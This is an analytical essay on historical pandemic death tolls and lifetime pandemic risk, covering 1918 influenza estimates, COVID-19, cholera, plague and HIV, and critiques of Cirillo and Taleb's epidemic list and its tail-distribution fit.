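Spreeuwenberg and colleagues worked only from registers. They used thirteen countries, most of them European, with 159 million people, and added British India with 243 million. Together they had about a fifth of the world's population. After removing the effects of the First World War and of long-term trends, they averaged the excess death rates and applied the average to the whole world's population. This gave 17.4 million deaths in 1918 and 1919, or 11.2 million without India.

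The two teams' estimates for Europe are similar. Johnson and Mueller estimate 2.3 million deaths there, or 4.8 per thousand people, and the thirteen countries used by Spreeuwenberg and colleagues had a rate of 5.9 per thousand. Almost all of the gap of more than 30 million deaths between their totals comes from outside Europe. Johnson and Mueller attribute 26 to 36 million deaths to Asia alone, where they had few death registers outside India and Japan.

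The lower estimate is questionable because it seems to give each country equal weight regardless of population. Adding India raised the average excess for 1918 from 487 to 788 per 100,000. If each of the fourteen places counted equally, India's rate must have been about 4,700 per 100,000, or 4.7 percent. A World Economic Forum (2020) article based on 43 countries gives a similar rate for India, 5.2 percent over the whole pandemic. India therefore seems to have had one-fourteenth of the weight, although it had 60 percent of the people in the sample.

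If the roughly 1.6 billion people outside India had died at the same rate as people in the mostly European countries, there would have been about 9 million deaths. According to a 1986 study by the historian Ian Mills, India registered another 10 million excess deaths, not counting those that officials missed. This rough total of 19 million is already above 17.4 million, even though it assumes that influenza was no deadlier in China, Java or West Africa than in the Netherlands.

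That assumption is probably wrong. A 2006 study by Murray and colleagues, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that death rates in 1918–1920 varied more than thirtyfold between countries with usable data. Rates were higher where incomes were lower, and the countries with the best registers were mostly rich. The average death rate in those countries is therefore too low for the rest of the world.

Spreeuwenberg and colleagues reply that India's estimated toll includes deaths from other causes. Deaths there were above normal in every month of 1918 and 1919, including months when influenza was not spreading widely. The death rate had also been high in 1917, and children under 15 had the largest relative increase in deaths, unlike elsewhere. They conclude that famine and diseases such as malaria account for part of the excess. *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global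 deaths* (2018), published by Nivel, the Dutch institute where they work, gives the same reason for calling earlier Indian estimates too high.

Their point about 1918 is fair, since that year brought one of India's three worst recorded droughts and a steep rise in food prices, but the correction is limited. They put the excess in the first eight months of 1918 at 77 deaths per 100,000 a month. At that rate, the excess for the full year would be 924 per 100,000, or about a fifth of India's total excess. Some of the remaining deaths probably required both hunger and influenza. Whether to count these as pandemic deaths is partly a matter of definition, although most of these people would have survived the year without the virus.

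The larger question is how many deaths Indian officials failed to register. In many villages the people who reported deaths had no medical training, and according to Tumbe the system broke down when the epidemic was at its worst. The registers also left out most of the princely states, where Indian rulers governed about a fifth of the population under British supremacy. Mills multiplied his 10 million by 1.7 to allow for missing deaths and got 17 million. When he compared censuses instead, he got 18.5 million.

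Tumbe extended the census method to 566 districts with 96 percent of the subcontinent's people. He estimated population growth before and after 1918 and measured the drop between the two trends. The drop was 17.5 million people in the British-ruled districts and 30 million in the whole subcontinent. The difference would mean that roughly one person in six died in the princely states, which is hard to believe because some of them, including Mysore and Kashmir, gained population between 1911 and 1921. Tumbe treats 30 million as an upper limit, partly because the demographer Kenneth Hill found that much of the census shortfall came from a fall in births. He concludes that more than 20 million people died, or about 6.4 percent of the population.

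Registers and censuses also disagree in Japan. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) uses population counts to estimate a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.7 percent of the population, while estimates from death records range from 257,000 to 481,000. If the higher estimate is right, even an Asian country with a working register missed at least three-quarters of its pandemic deaths. A fall in births could explain part of the difference here too.

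Johnson and Mueller used 1.5 million deaths for Indonesia, while another estimate is 4.3 million for Java alone. The magazine Inside Indonesia reports Pierre van der Eng's 2023 estimate of 1.47 million deaths on Java, about 3.9 percent of its people. It argues that this figure is too low because the calculation starts from an underestimate of earlier population growth. For China, Johnson and Mueller give 4 to 9.5 million deaths. One historian infers from the scarcity of records mentioning the pandemic that it largely spared the country. Johnson and Mueller reject that inference, but they have no Chinese death register to use instead.

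In 2020 the economist Robert Barro and colleagues published a global estimate of 39 million deaths. It draws on 43 countries that had 89 percent of the world's people, but it isn't independent of Johnson and Mueller's estimate because it uses some of their country figures.

The lower figures add up to about 30 million deaths: 17 million in India, 4 million in China, 3 million in the rest of Asia, 2.4 million in Africa, and 4 million in Europe, the Americas and Oceania. With 20 million for India and the highest figures for China, Java and Japan, the total is about 45 million. The pandemic therefore probably killed between 1.6 and 2.5 percent of the world's population. A toll of 50 million is possible. A toll of 100 million is very unlikely, and Spreeuwenberg and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because that many deaths would make the world's death rate about as high as that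 of India, which most researchers consider one of the worst-hit countries.

### When a pandemic ends

Johnson and Mueller count influenza deaths up to 1920, while Spreeuwenberg and colleagues stop at the end of 1919. The end date affects the toll more than a gap of a few months would suggest, because influenza returned in some places in 1920, notably in Scandinavia. Historians disagree about whether that was a fourth wave or a new epidemic.

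Schroeder and colleagues copied influenza death rates for 1895 to 1956 from the annual reports of health officers in eight British cities. Large outbreaks kept returning after the main waves of 1918–1919, and London's officers described epidemics in 1922, 1927, 1929, 1933 and 1937. Between 1920 and 1929 influenza killed nearly as many people in these cities as it had in the main waves, and the average death rate was two to four times the rate in the decade before the pandemic. American data show the same pattern, as do data for England and Wales after other pandemics.

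To measure the risk behind these outbreaks, they treated each year's death rate as a random draw from a distribution in which most years are mild and a few are very bad. They let the chance of a bad year shrink over time and estimated the speed of the decline from the data. The risk stayed high for about two decades, during which influenza had a roughly 20 to 40 percent chance each year of killing more than 500 people per million. The pandemics of 1847 and 1890 peaked at about that rate.

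Moving the end date from 1919 to 1929 would raise the toll in the British cities by perhaps half to three-quarters, after subtracting the deaths that were normal before 1918. Applying that ratio to the world is risky because the city figures come from one rich country and cover only deaths that doctors recorded as influenza, which leaves out many pneumonia deaths. Geneticists have also tied only some of the later outbreaks to descendants of the 1918 virus.

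A pandemic's death count has no natural stopping point, because descendants of the virus can circulate for a century. Seasonal influenza kills 389,000 people a year, so in five to ten years it kills as many people as the 1968 pandemic did.

### COVID-19

Three groups have published figures for excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, 18.2 million, and *The Economist* 17.8 million. These are 0.19 to 0.23 percent of the world's population. Only *The Economist* continued its estimate, which reached 27 million by November 2023, or 0.34 percent. All of these estimates are far above the number of confirmed deaths.

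Like the historians of 1918, all three groups lacked good death registers for some countries. Where registers were good, they compared deaths with those of earlier years. Elsewhere they used statistical models to predict excess deaths from data such as the age of the population, the number of tests and government policies. Their highest estimate to the end of 2021 is only about 23 percent above their lowest, whereas Johnson and Mueller's 50 million for the 1918 pandemic is nearly three times the 17.4 million of Spreeuwenberg and colleagues. Better registers probably explain much of the closer agreement, but the three groups also used similar data and methods, so they could share errors.

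Estimates of COVID-19 deaths also depend on the end date. About a third of the deaths in *The Economist*'s total came after 2021, the last year covered by the two health organisations' estimates.

### Cholera, plague and HIV

Some pandemics kill over decades. The usual count is seven cholera pandemics since 1817, though Tumbe treats the first six as one long pandemic. He estimates that epidemic cholera killed at least 19 million people between 1817 and 1920, equal to 1.5 percent of the world's population in 1870. Where sources disagreed about deaths outside India, he used the lower number. Russia lost about 3 million people, and Egypt lost the equivalent of a tenth of its 1870 population.

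Cholera was also endemic in India, so Tumbe had to separate epidemic deaths from ordinary ones. Registers for 1877 to 1920 list 16.5 million cholera deaths. About 300,000 people died of cholera each year even without an epidemic, which accounts for 13.2 million. The other 3.3 million, the epidemic deaths, equal a quarter of the endemic deaths. He applied the same proportion to the whole period and got 31 million endemic and 8 million epidemic deaths. Including the endemic deaths would raise the world total from 19 to 50 million and the fraction killed from 1.5 to 3.9 percent, so whether to count them matters about as much as the whole dispute over the 1918 death toll.

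The third plague pandemic spread from Hong Kong in 1894 and reached Bombay in 1896. By 1938, about 13 million deaths had been registered worldwide, 95 percent of them in India. Tumbe adds a fifth to the Indian figure for unregistered deaths, which brings the worldwide total to nearly 16 million, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. The correction may be too small, since Indian census officials thought the true number of deaths was at least 35 percent above the registered number.

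HIV has killed a comparable share of people. Our World in Data gives 33 million deaths between 1981 and 2022, and UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, has since published cumulative totals above 40 million. These totals are between 0.5 and 0.7 percent of the average world population over those years. The estimates come from models that combine surveys, knowledge of how the virus spreads and death records where countries keep them. About 600,000 people still die of HIV each year, so any total soon goes out of date. Antiretroviral drugs prevent 1.5 million deaths a year.

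Lists of pandemics often leave out HIV because it has no waves and no clear end, and many also leave out cholera and plague after 1800. Smallpox also gets little attention, although the epidemic of 1871–1872 killed about as large a share of the Dutch population as influenza did in 1918. Cholera, plague and HIV together killed close to 3 percent of the world's people, counting each toll as a share of the population at the time. That is about as much as all five influenza pandemics since 1889 and COVID-19 combined, if the 1918 toll was 30 to 45 million. A list that includes only short pandemics therefore misses about half of the recorded pandemic deaths since 1817.

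## The lifetime risk found by adding up recorded pandemic deaths

Cirillo and Taleb list 72 epidemics, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19, with a low, a central and a high death toll for each and the world population at the time. Dividing each central toll by that population and adding up the results gives 0.80, so the epidemics killed the equivalent of 80 percent of one world population. The list spans 2,449 years, so the annual death rate is 0.80 / 2,449, or 0.033 percent. Over a 70-year life, rL is 0.0229 and the lifetime risk is 1 − exp(−0.0229), or 2.3 percent, which is about one person in 44.

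Nine epidemics supply nearly all of it:

| Epidemic | Central toll | Fraction killed | Share of the lifetime risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 137.5 million | 35.1% | 1.00 |
| Plague of Justinian | 62.5 million | 29.3% | 0.84 |
| Antonine Plague | 7.5 million | 3.7% | 0.11 |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 58.5 million | 2.5% | 0.07 |
| *Cocoliztli* in Mexico, 1545–1548 | 10 million | 2.2% | 0.06 |
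| Third plague pandemic | 18.5 million | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1520 | 6.5 million | 1.4% | 0.04 |
| Smallpox in Japan, 735–737 | 2 million | 0.9% | 0.03 |
| HIV | 30 million | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| The other 63 | 18 million | 2.5% | 0.07 |

Counting only deaths from bubonic plague and influenza gives a lifetime risk of 2.0 percent. This leaves out the Plague of Athens, the Antonine Plague and the Plague of Cyprian, which were probably other diseases. Almost all of the risk comes from plague, and influenza contributes less than 0.1 percentage points, which seems far too little for a disease that caused five pandemics after 1889.

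The reason is that the list has no influenza deaths before 1889, but the calculation still spreads the later ones over all 2,449 years. Dividing the same deaths by the 132 years from 1889 to 2020 gives a lifetime risk from influenza of 1.4 percent. That figure is probably too high, because the period opens with a pandemic and includes the worst influenza pandemic on record. Starting in 1700 instead gives 0.6 percent, but this counts no deaths from the influenza pandemics of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. If influenza has always been roughly as deadly as it has since 1700, the 2.3 percent figure is about half a percentage point too low for this reason.

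### Faults in the list

More than fifty of the 72 rows cite Wikipedia's list of epidemics as it stood on 30 March 2020. The toll for HIV comes from an infographic on the website Visual Capitalist, and several cholera and plague tolls come from a web page that compares epidemics with COVID-19. One row, the plague in the Kingdom of Naples in 1656–1658, cites an article in a medical journal. The source numbers in the table are one lower than those in the reference list, so the number beside the Plague of Justinian leads to the World Health Organization's page on COVID-19.

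Cirillo and Taleb finished the paper in April 2020 and counted 133,500 COVID-19 deaths. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, about 165 times as many and roughly 0.28 percent of the world's population. Using the WHO figure raises the lifetime risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, because it adds only about 0.28 percentage points to a total of 80 percent.

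The list also mixes pandemics with local outbreaks, such as smallpox in Montreal in 1885, which killed about 3,000 people, cholera in Copenhagen in 1853 and three plagues on Malta. The 54 entries with a central estimate below one million deaths together add 0.9 percentage points to the total of 80 percent, so removing them would barely change the result. Larger regional epidemics matter a little. The three Mexican epidemics of the sixteenth century account for 4.0 of the 80 points, and none of them was a pandemic by a definition that requires several continents.

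Some of the larger modern entries are badly off, in both directions:

- **Cholera.** The first six pandemics total 2.6 million deaths, whereas Tumbe's estimate for epidemic cholera is at least 19 million.
- **Plague after 1855.** The table divides 18.5 million deaths by the world population of the mid-nineteenth century, although most of the victims died after 1896, when the population was larger. The result is 1.5 percent, against the 0.8 percent that follows from Tumbe's toll.
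- **Influenza in 1918.** The central toll of 58.5 million is simply the midpoint between 17 and 100 million, and it is too high. But the table divides it by 2.3 billion people when about 1.8 billion were alive. The two errors nearly cancel, and the resulting 2.5 percent is at the top of the plausible range.
- **HIV.** The toll of 30 million is out of date, since UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) counts 44.2 million deaths since the epidemic began. The table divides by an average population for 1920 to 2020, however, although nearly all the deaths came after 1981. The newer toll over the right population gives about 0.7 percent instead of 0.8.

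Replacing all of these, along with COVID-19 and the influenza pandemic of 1889, raises the total from 80 to about 80.5 percent. The modern half of the list could contain much larger errors with little effect on the long-run estimate. The same errors matter far more when the calculation uses only recent centuries, because the total is then much smaller.

### Changing one choice at a time

Each row below changes only one part of the calculation. The sum includes epidemics that began in the starting year or later, except that the first of the two rows starting in 1946 also includes HIV. The list dates HIV from 1920, but nearly all its deaths came after 1946. The three rows that start in 1900 or 1946 use WHO's toll for COVID-19 and end in 2023; the others end in 2020.

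| Choice | Sum of fractions killed | Years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list, central tolls, 70-year life | 80% | 2,449 | 2.3% |
| Low tolls | 41% | 2,449 | 1.2% |
| High tolls | 118% | 2,449 | 3.3% |
| Plague and influenza only | 70% | 2,449 | 2.0% |
| Plague of Justinian and Black Death halved | 48% | 2,449 | 1.4% |
| Plague of Justinian and Black Death removed | 16% | 2,449 | 0.4% |
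| Start in AD 1 | 80% | 2,020 | 2.7% |
| Start in 1331 | 45% | 690 | 4.5% |
| Start in 1354 | 10% | 667 | 1.0% |
| Start in 1500 | 10% | 521 | 1.3% |
| Start in 1900 | 3.8% | 124 | 2.1% |
| Start in 1946 | 1.2% | 78 | 1.1% |
| Start in 1946, without HIV | 0.4% | 78 | 0.3% |
| 30-year life | 80% | 2,449 | 1.0% |

The sum for the high tolls can exceed 100 percent because each epidemic's toll is a share of a different population.

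The lifetime risk calculated from this list depends most on whether the list includes the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. Removing those two of the 72 entries cuts the risk to a fifth of its original value. The starting year matters mainly because it determines whether these two events are counted. Cirillo and Taleb date the Black Death from 1331 to 1353, so a record starting in 1331 gives a lifetime risk of 4.5 percent and one starting in 1354 gives 1.0 percent. Neither year is a natural starting point, but a researcher who starts "in the later Middle Ages" has to either include or exclude the Black Death.

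The disputes over the size of the death tolls seem to matter less. Switching from the low to the high estimate for all 72 tolls changes the lifetime risk by a factor of less than three, and the true tolls are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. Halving the tolls of the two great plagues lowers the risk from 2.3 to 1.4 percent. The central estimates for those plagues are more likely to be too high than too low, so 1.4 percent is the better estimate from the whole record.

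The sum includes the plagues as examples of what a new disease can do to a population with no immunity and no treatment. One argument for removing them entirely is that antibiotics have made another Black Death impossible, which is reasonable for bubonic plague. But a researcher who removes them for that reason should also ask which of the remaining epidemics medicine could now stop, since most of those were plague, cholera or smallpox.

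The estimates from recent periods are close to the long-run figure, but they also depend on single events. The 1918 pandemic makes up two-thirds of the sum since 1900. Using its lowest and highest published death tolls, 17.4 and 100 million, and the correct world population changes the estimate from 2.1 percent to 1.3 or 3.8 percent. Without the 1918 pandemic, it would be 0.7 percent. The sum leaves out the third plague pandemic because the list dates it from 1855, before the cut-off. Spreading its deaths evenly over the listed dates and counting those after 1900 would add about half a percentage point.

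The American epidemics have a similar influence on a record that starts in 1500, where the three in Mexico account for 40 percent of the deaths. Replacing their toll with Our World in Data's estimate for the whole of the Americas, a population decline of 48 million that includes deaths from conquest and forced labour, would raise the lifetime risk from 1.3 to 2.2 percent. The true figure for disease probably lies between the two.

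For the period after 1946, the lifetime risk depends on whether HIV counts as a pandemic. With HIV it is 1.1 percent, or about 1.0 percent with the newer toll and population. Without HIV, the sum consists of two moderate influenza pandemics, a mild one and COVID-19, and the lifetime risk is 0.3 percent, or 0.4 percent with *The Economist*'s toll of 27 million for COVID-19. Leaving HIV out because it is slow makes little sense in an estimate of the chance of being killed. A better reason to treat it separately is that its future deaths can be partly predicted. UNAIDS estimates 570,000 deaths in 2025, down from 2.1 million in 2004. If deaths stayed at the 2025 level for a whole lifetime, the risk from HIV alone would be about 0.5 percent.

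Even if every death toll were exact, the estimate would be very uncertain, because two events are a very small sample. Suppose that plagues on this scale strike at random, at an unknown average rate, and that each kills about 32 percent of the world's population. The standard 95 percent limits for a count of two are about 0.24 and 7.2, so the expected number of such plagues over 2,449 years could plausibly be anywhere in that range. The lifetime risk would then be between 0.7 and 6.8 percent. This calculation also assumes that such a plague was equally likely in every century, which is the assumption most in doubt.

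### Averaging the deaths of each year

The same arithmetic gives a far higher risk with the estimates in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an article by Vasco Grilo on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Grilo estimated the fraction of the world's population that epidemics killed each year from 1500 to 2023. The mean is 0.236 percent, which implies a 15 percent risk over a 70-year lifetime. Cirillo and Taleb's list gives 1.3 percent for the same starting year.

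Grilo took the death tolls in *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)*, compiled by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), and added COVID-19. Grilo spread each epidemic's deaths evenly from its first year to its last, and assumed 5,000 deaths where the dataset recorded only that an epidemic killed fewer than 10,000 people. Neither step affects the mean much.

Grilo then assumed that the records miss most deaths in earlier centuries, and divided each year's recorded deaths by the share of deaths assumed to have been recorded. That share was 4 percent in 1400, 10 percent in 1700, 22.5 percent in 1800, 90 percent in 1900 and 100 percent in 2000, with linear interpolation between those dates. The percentages come from Grilo's earlier analysis of wars, where they agreed with guesses by Peter Brecke, who built a catalogue of conflicts. Grilo had asked Marco Marani for equivalent figures on epidemics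 but had not received a reply.

Under this rule, the records for 1520 include 6.4 percent of deaths, so Grilo multiplied that year's recorded toll by about 16. With this kind of adjustment, epidemics killed an estimated 10.1 percent of humanity in 1519 and 10.3 percent in 1520, as smallpox reached Hispaniola and then Mexico. These are the two worst years in the series, followed by 1545 to 1548, during the first *cocoliztli* epidemic, at about 7.3 percent per year, and 1576 to 1578, during the second, at about 2 percent per year.

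Those nine years, out of 524, make up about 45 percent of all the deaths in the series, or roughly 260 million. That total is impossible. With a world population of 461 million, the figures for 1519 and 1520 alone come to more than 90 million deaths, mostly in the Americas. Our World in Data uses an estimate of only about 54 million people for the whole of the Americas before Columbus.

Without the correction, the nine years add up to 3.8 percent of the world's population, close to the 4.0 percent for the three Mexican epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list. The multiplier therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between the two sources' figures for Mexico.

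The tolls for the Mexican epidemics are already historians' estimates of total deaths, so multiplying them by 16 counts the unrecorded victims twice. The correction might still give about the right sum over five centuries, because catalogues miss many early epidemics, especially outside Europe, and the extra deaths in 1520 could stand in for the missing ones. But the missing epidemics tend to be smaller than the famous ones, so scaling up the largest recorded events is a poor way to replace them.

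The American epidemics explain only about half of the gap between the two periods in the series. Without the nine years, the mean would be 0.13 percent a year, which implies a lifetime risk of about 9 percent. Most of the rest of the gap comes from applying the same correction to other epidemics before 1900. For example, the correction multiplies recorded deaths in 1770 by more than five, and that year ranks tenth at 1.45 percent.

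Marani and colleagues were more cautious with their own data. They fitted their distribution only to epidemics from 1600 to 1945, because reliable death tolls become more common with the public records of the seventeenth century. The nine worst years in Grilo's series all fall in the sixteenth century, which Marani and colleagues left out.

From 1900 onward, when the correction is small, Grilo's mean is 0.0287 percent a year. That implies a lifetime risk of 2.0 percent, close to the 2.1 percent from Cirillo and Taleb's list for the same period. The agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic, but both figures depend on the same 1918 pandemic. Grilo also preferred this period for estimating the expected toll because earlier years are arguably not that informative. At the 2021 population, the mean rate comes to 2.28 million deaths a year, which would have ranked sixth among causes of death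 that year.

The annual fractions in Grilo's series trend downward by about 1 percent a year, and a straight line through their logarithms accounts for 38.5 percent of their variation. The correction for missing deaths makes the fall steeper because it multiplies early deaths most. Grilo guessed that the trend would still be downward under other assumptions about missing deaths. In the article's comments, a reader named Jeff objected to including the 1500s because no large population today is isolated from the world's common diseases, as the peoples of the Americas were. Grilo agreed that including those epidemics overstates the natural risk.

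### A count of catastrophes

Another published base rate covers large catastrophes of every kind, not only pandemics. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated it in *Base Rates for Catastrophe* as a starting point for forecasting large risks. He counted the events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population in less than ten years. To do this, he wrote a script that combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 11 events, or about 2 percent a year.

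Six of the 11 are famines, two are the world wars and three are epidemics: smallpox in Mexico in 1520, the *cocoliztli* epidemic of 1545–1548 and influenza in 1918. The rate for epidemics is therefore about 0.6 percent a year. Using the 2 percent figure as the frequency of pandemics would overstate it more than threefold.

The list also gives the size of each event, so the same calculation works here. The 11 events together killed 16.9 percent of the world's population over 523 years, which gives a lifetime risk of 2.2 percent. This is almost the same as the 2.3 percent from Cirillo and Taleb's whole list, but only by coincidence, because it is the risk of dying in any war, famine or epidemic large enough to make the list. The three epidemics account for 5.2 of the 16.9 percentage points, which gives a lifetime risk of 0.7 percent. That is about half the 1.3 percent from Cirillo and Taleb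 for the same starting year, mainly because the rule excludes slow pandemics, such as HIV and the third plague pandemic, and everything that killed less than 1 percent.

For the full period since AD 1, Steinhardt's list has five epidemics, which killed a combined 47 percent of the world population and give a lifetime risk of 1.6 percent. Part of the difference from Cirillo and Taleb's 2.7 percent comes from how the two sources reduce a range to one number. Steinhardt uses 122 million deaths for the Black Death and 41 million for the 1918 pandemic, the geometric means of the ranges 75–200 million and 17–100 million. Cirillo and Taleb use the midpoints of the same ranges, 137.5 and 58.5 million. For the Plague of Justinian, Steinhardt uses 39 million and Cirillo and Taleb use 62.5 million. Because both works rely on Wikipedia's list, comparing them tests their methods but gives little evidence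 about whether the tolls are right.

Steinhardt's categories also overlap. He points out that the worst epidemics struck populations that famine had already weakened, and that disease caused many of the deaths in wars and famines. Dividing a catastrophe's deaths among its causes takes the same kind of judgement as deciding how many deaths in India in 1918 were due to influenza and how many to drought.

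### Counting every year equally, or every person

The calculation gives each year in the record the same weight, so 541, when about 213 million people were alive, counts as much as 2019, when more than 7.6 billion were. This weighting is right for estimating what share of people pandemics would kill if the next 70 years were like a random sample of years from the record.

A historian might ask instead what share of the people who have lived since antiquity died in a pandemic. Every person should then count equally, so the answer is deaths divided by births. The central tolls on Cirillo and Taleb's list add up to 351 million. The weights of individual events change a lot under this method. The Plague of Justinian makes up 37 percent of the summed fractions but only 18 percent of the deaths, while the 1918 pandemic rises from 3 to 17 percent.

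Births are also uncertain. According to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation in Washington, about 62 billion people were born between AD 1 and 2022. Dividing 351 million by 62 billion gives 0.57 percent, or one person in 177. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a reconstruction published on a personal website, implies about 45 billion births over the same period, which raises the share to about 0.8 percent. (Estimates for the whole of human existence differ even more. PRB gives 117 billion, Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives 93 billion and the 2026 reconstruction gives 66 billion.)

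The difference comes mainly from the assumed life expectancy. In a population of stable size, the birth rate is one divided by life expectancy. PRB uses 60 births a year per 1,000 people from AD 1 to 1750, which implies a life expectancy of under 17 years. The 2026 reconstruction found almost no documented population with a sustained life expectancy below 20. It uses 24 years for farming populations, with a likely range of 20 to 29. Census papyri suggest 20 to 25 years for Roman Egypt, and skeletons suggest 24 for medieval Japan. The global average was still only about 29 in 1800. The lower count of births fits this evidence better, so 0.8 percent is the more credible share.

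Updating the death tolls changes this share more than it changes the 2.3 percent, because modern pandemics account for more of it. With the newer totals for HIV and COVID-19, the deaths rise to about 387 million and the share to roughly 0.85 percent.

That is still less than a third of the 2.7 percent that equal weighting of years gives for the same period. Two changes produce the drop, and the much smaller one is counting people instead of years. The yearly world populations in the 2026 reconstruction add up to about 1.2 trillion years of human life since AD 1. Dividing the 351 million deaths by this total gives 0.029 percent for each year of life lived, compared with 0.039 percent when every calendar year counts equally. For a 70-year life, that lowers the lifetime risk from 2.7 to 2.0 percent. The effect is fairly small because the 1918 pandemic and HIV partly make up for the reduced weight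 of the two great plagues.

The rest of the drop, from 2.0 to 0.8 percent, comes from shorter lives. People born since AD 1 lived an average of about 27 years, mostly because so many died in infancy. For the same reason, the last row of the sensitivity table shows a 1.0 percent risk for a 30-year life at the same annual death rate. A lower lifetime risk in the past therefore doesn't mean that pandemics were milder, because people had less time in which to die of one and were more likely to die of something else first.

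The share of past people killed by pandemics is the wrong number for someone who expects to live 70 years, even though it is the most literal reading of the historical record. The death rate per year of life lived is a better candidate than it first appears, because it gives more weight to recent centuries, when more people were alive and medicine and travel were closer to today's, without ignoring earlier ones. But it does so only because populations happened to grow, so a researcher who thinks recent conditions are a better guide would do better to choose a later starting year and defend that choice openly.

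## Estimates from fitted probability distributions

Adding up recorded deaths gives the right long-run death rate only if the record contains a fair sample of pandemics of every size. That is doubtful when a few enormous events cause most of the deaths, because even 2,500 years may be too short to include the largest ones. Statisticians therefore fit a probability distribution to the sizes of recorded epidemics and use it to estimate how likely larger ones are.

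### Why the recorded average can be too low

One more epidemic can greatly change the average death toll, whereas one more person hardly changes average height, because nobody is ten times taller than anybody else. Under a power law, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the shape parameter. A larger ξ means a fatter tail, so the chance falls more slowly as x grows. The table shows what different values of ξ imply for the chance of an epidemic ten times as deadly.

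| Shape (ξ) | How much rarer a tenfold larger epidemic is | Total deaths expected from the larger size, compared with the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | one-tenth |
| 1.0 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.4 | 5.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.62 | 4.1 times | 2.4 times |

When the shape parameter is below 1, large epidemics are so rare that small ones cause most of the deaths. When it is above 1, each step up in size adds more expected deaths than the step before, and because the distribution has no maximum size, its mean is infinite.

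If a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of a sample never settles, because every so often a new largest event pulls it up. The mean for pandemics must be finite, since no disease can kill more people than are alive, but a shape parameter above 1 still implies that the average depends mostly on events near that limit. Most samples contain no such event and give too low a figure, while the occasional sample that contains one gives a figure that is much too high.

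Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests which formula to fit. For a wide class of distributions, the events above a high threshold u approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

chance that the toll exceeds x, given that it exceeds u = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the events above the threshold. If ξ is positive, the formula approaches a power law for large x. If ξ is zero, the tail thins exponentially, and if ξ is negative, the events have a maximum size. Dutch engineers use this theory to decide how high to build sea dykes, because a dyke has to withstand the highest water.

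### Cirillo and Taleb's tail analysis

Cirillo and Taleb applied the theory to their 72 epidemics. They first tested whether the distribution of tolls has a finite mean, by going through the list in order and dividing the largest toll so far by the sum of all tolls so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as the list grows. It was 65 percent just after the Black Death, the eleventh entry, and still 39 percent after all 72, which they took as a sign that the mean is not finite.

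Since world population sets a limit, they needed a way to fit an unlimited distribution to limited data. They replaced each death toll Y with a stretched value:

stretched toll = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here H is the world population of 7.7 billion, and L is a small minimum toll. The formula barely changes small tolls but greatly increases those near H. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million, a toll of half of humanity becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll of all of humanity becomes infinite. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which can have an infinite mean, to the transformed tolls, and then reversed the transformation to get a finite average in actual deaths. They call this average the "shadow mean" because it includes events that do not appear in the data.

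The fit uses a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which 25 of the 72 epidemics reach. The fitted distribution has a shape parameter of 1.62 and a scale parameter of about 1.17 million, and it matches the large epidemics on the list fairly well. It predicts that 19 percent of epidemics above the threshold kill more than 10 million people and about 5 percent kill more than 100 million. Of the 25 on the list, five (20 percent) killed more than 10 million and one (4 percent) killed more than 100 million.

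The shadow mean above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, while the 25 recorded tolls above it average 13.9 million. Combining the shadow mean with the tolls of smaller epidemics raised the average for all epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million. On these figures, the recorded average is too low by about a third.

The published parameters imply a much larger gap. With a shape of 1.62, a scale of 1.17 million and a limit of 7.7 billion, the average for epidemics above the threshold is about 57 million. Reducing the scale to about 212,000 first gives 20.1 million, but that scale already allows for the 65 percent of epidemics that never reach the threshold. If that is how Cirillo and Taleb calculated it, 20.1 million is the average for all epidemics and should be compared with the recorded average of 4.9 million, not 13.9 million. The recorded average would then be too low by a factor of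 four.

About 70 percent of the estimated average of 57 million deaths comes from epidemics that kill more than a billion people. No epidemic on record has been that deadly. Under the fit, roughly one in 90 epidemics above the threshold would be, or about one every 9,000 years. A list of 25 large epidemics would have about a 75 percent chance of containing none, so their absence from the record is consistent with the fit.

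Cirillo and Taleb tested how much the shape depends on errors in the data. They made 10,000 copies of the list with each toll changed at random by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics removed at random. The shape stayed above 1 in every copy with altered tolls, and averaged 1.62. But the two largest tolls on the list are uncertain by a factor of several, far more than 20 percent. Removing epidemics also can't make up for the ones that chroniclers never recorded.

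The standard error of the shape is 0.52, so the 95 percent range runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. In the lower part of that range, the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this in a footnote but argue that the variance would still be infinite and a sample average unreliable. Their argument holds for any shape above 0.5, which covers the whole range.

### The log-normal alternative

The same data also fit a distribution with a finite mean. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) compared the power law with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal tail can be very long, but it thins faster and faster as tolls rise.

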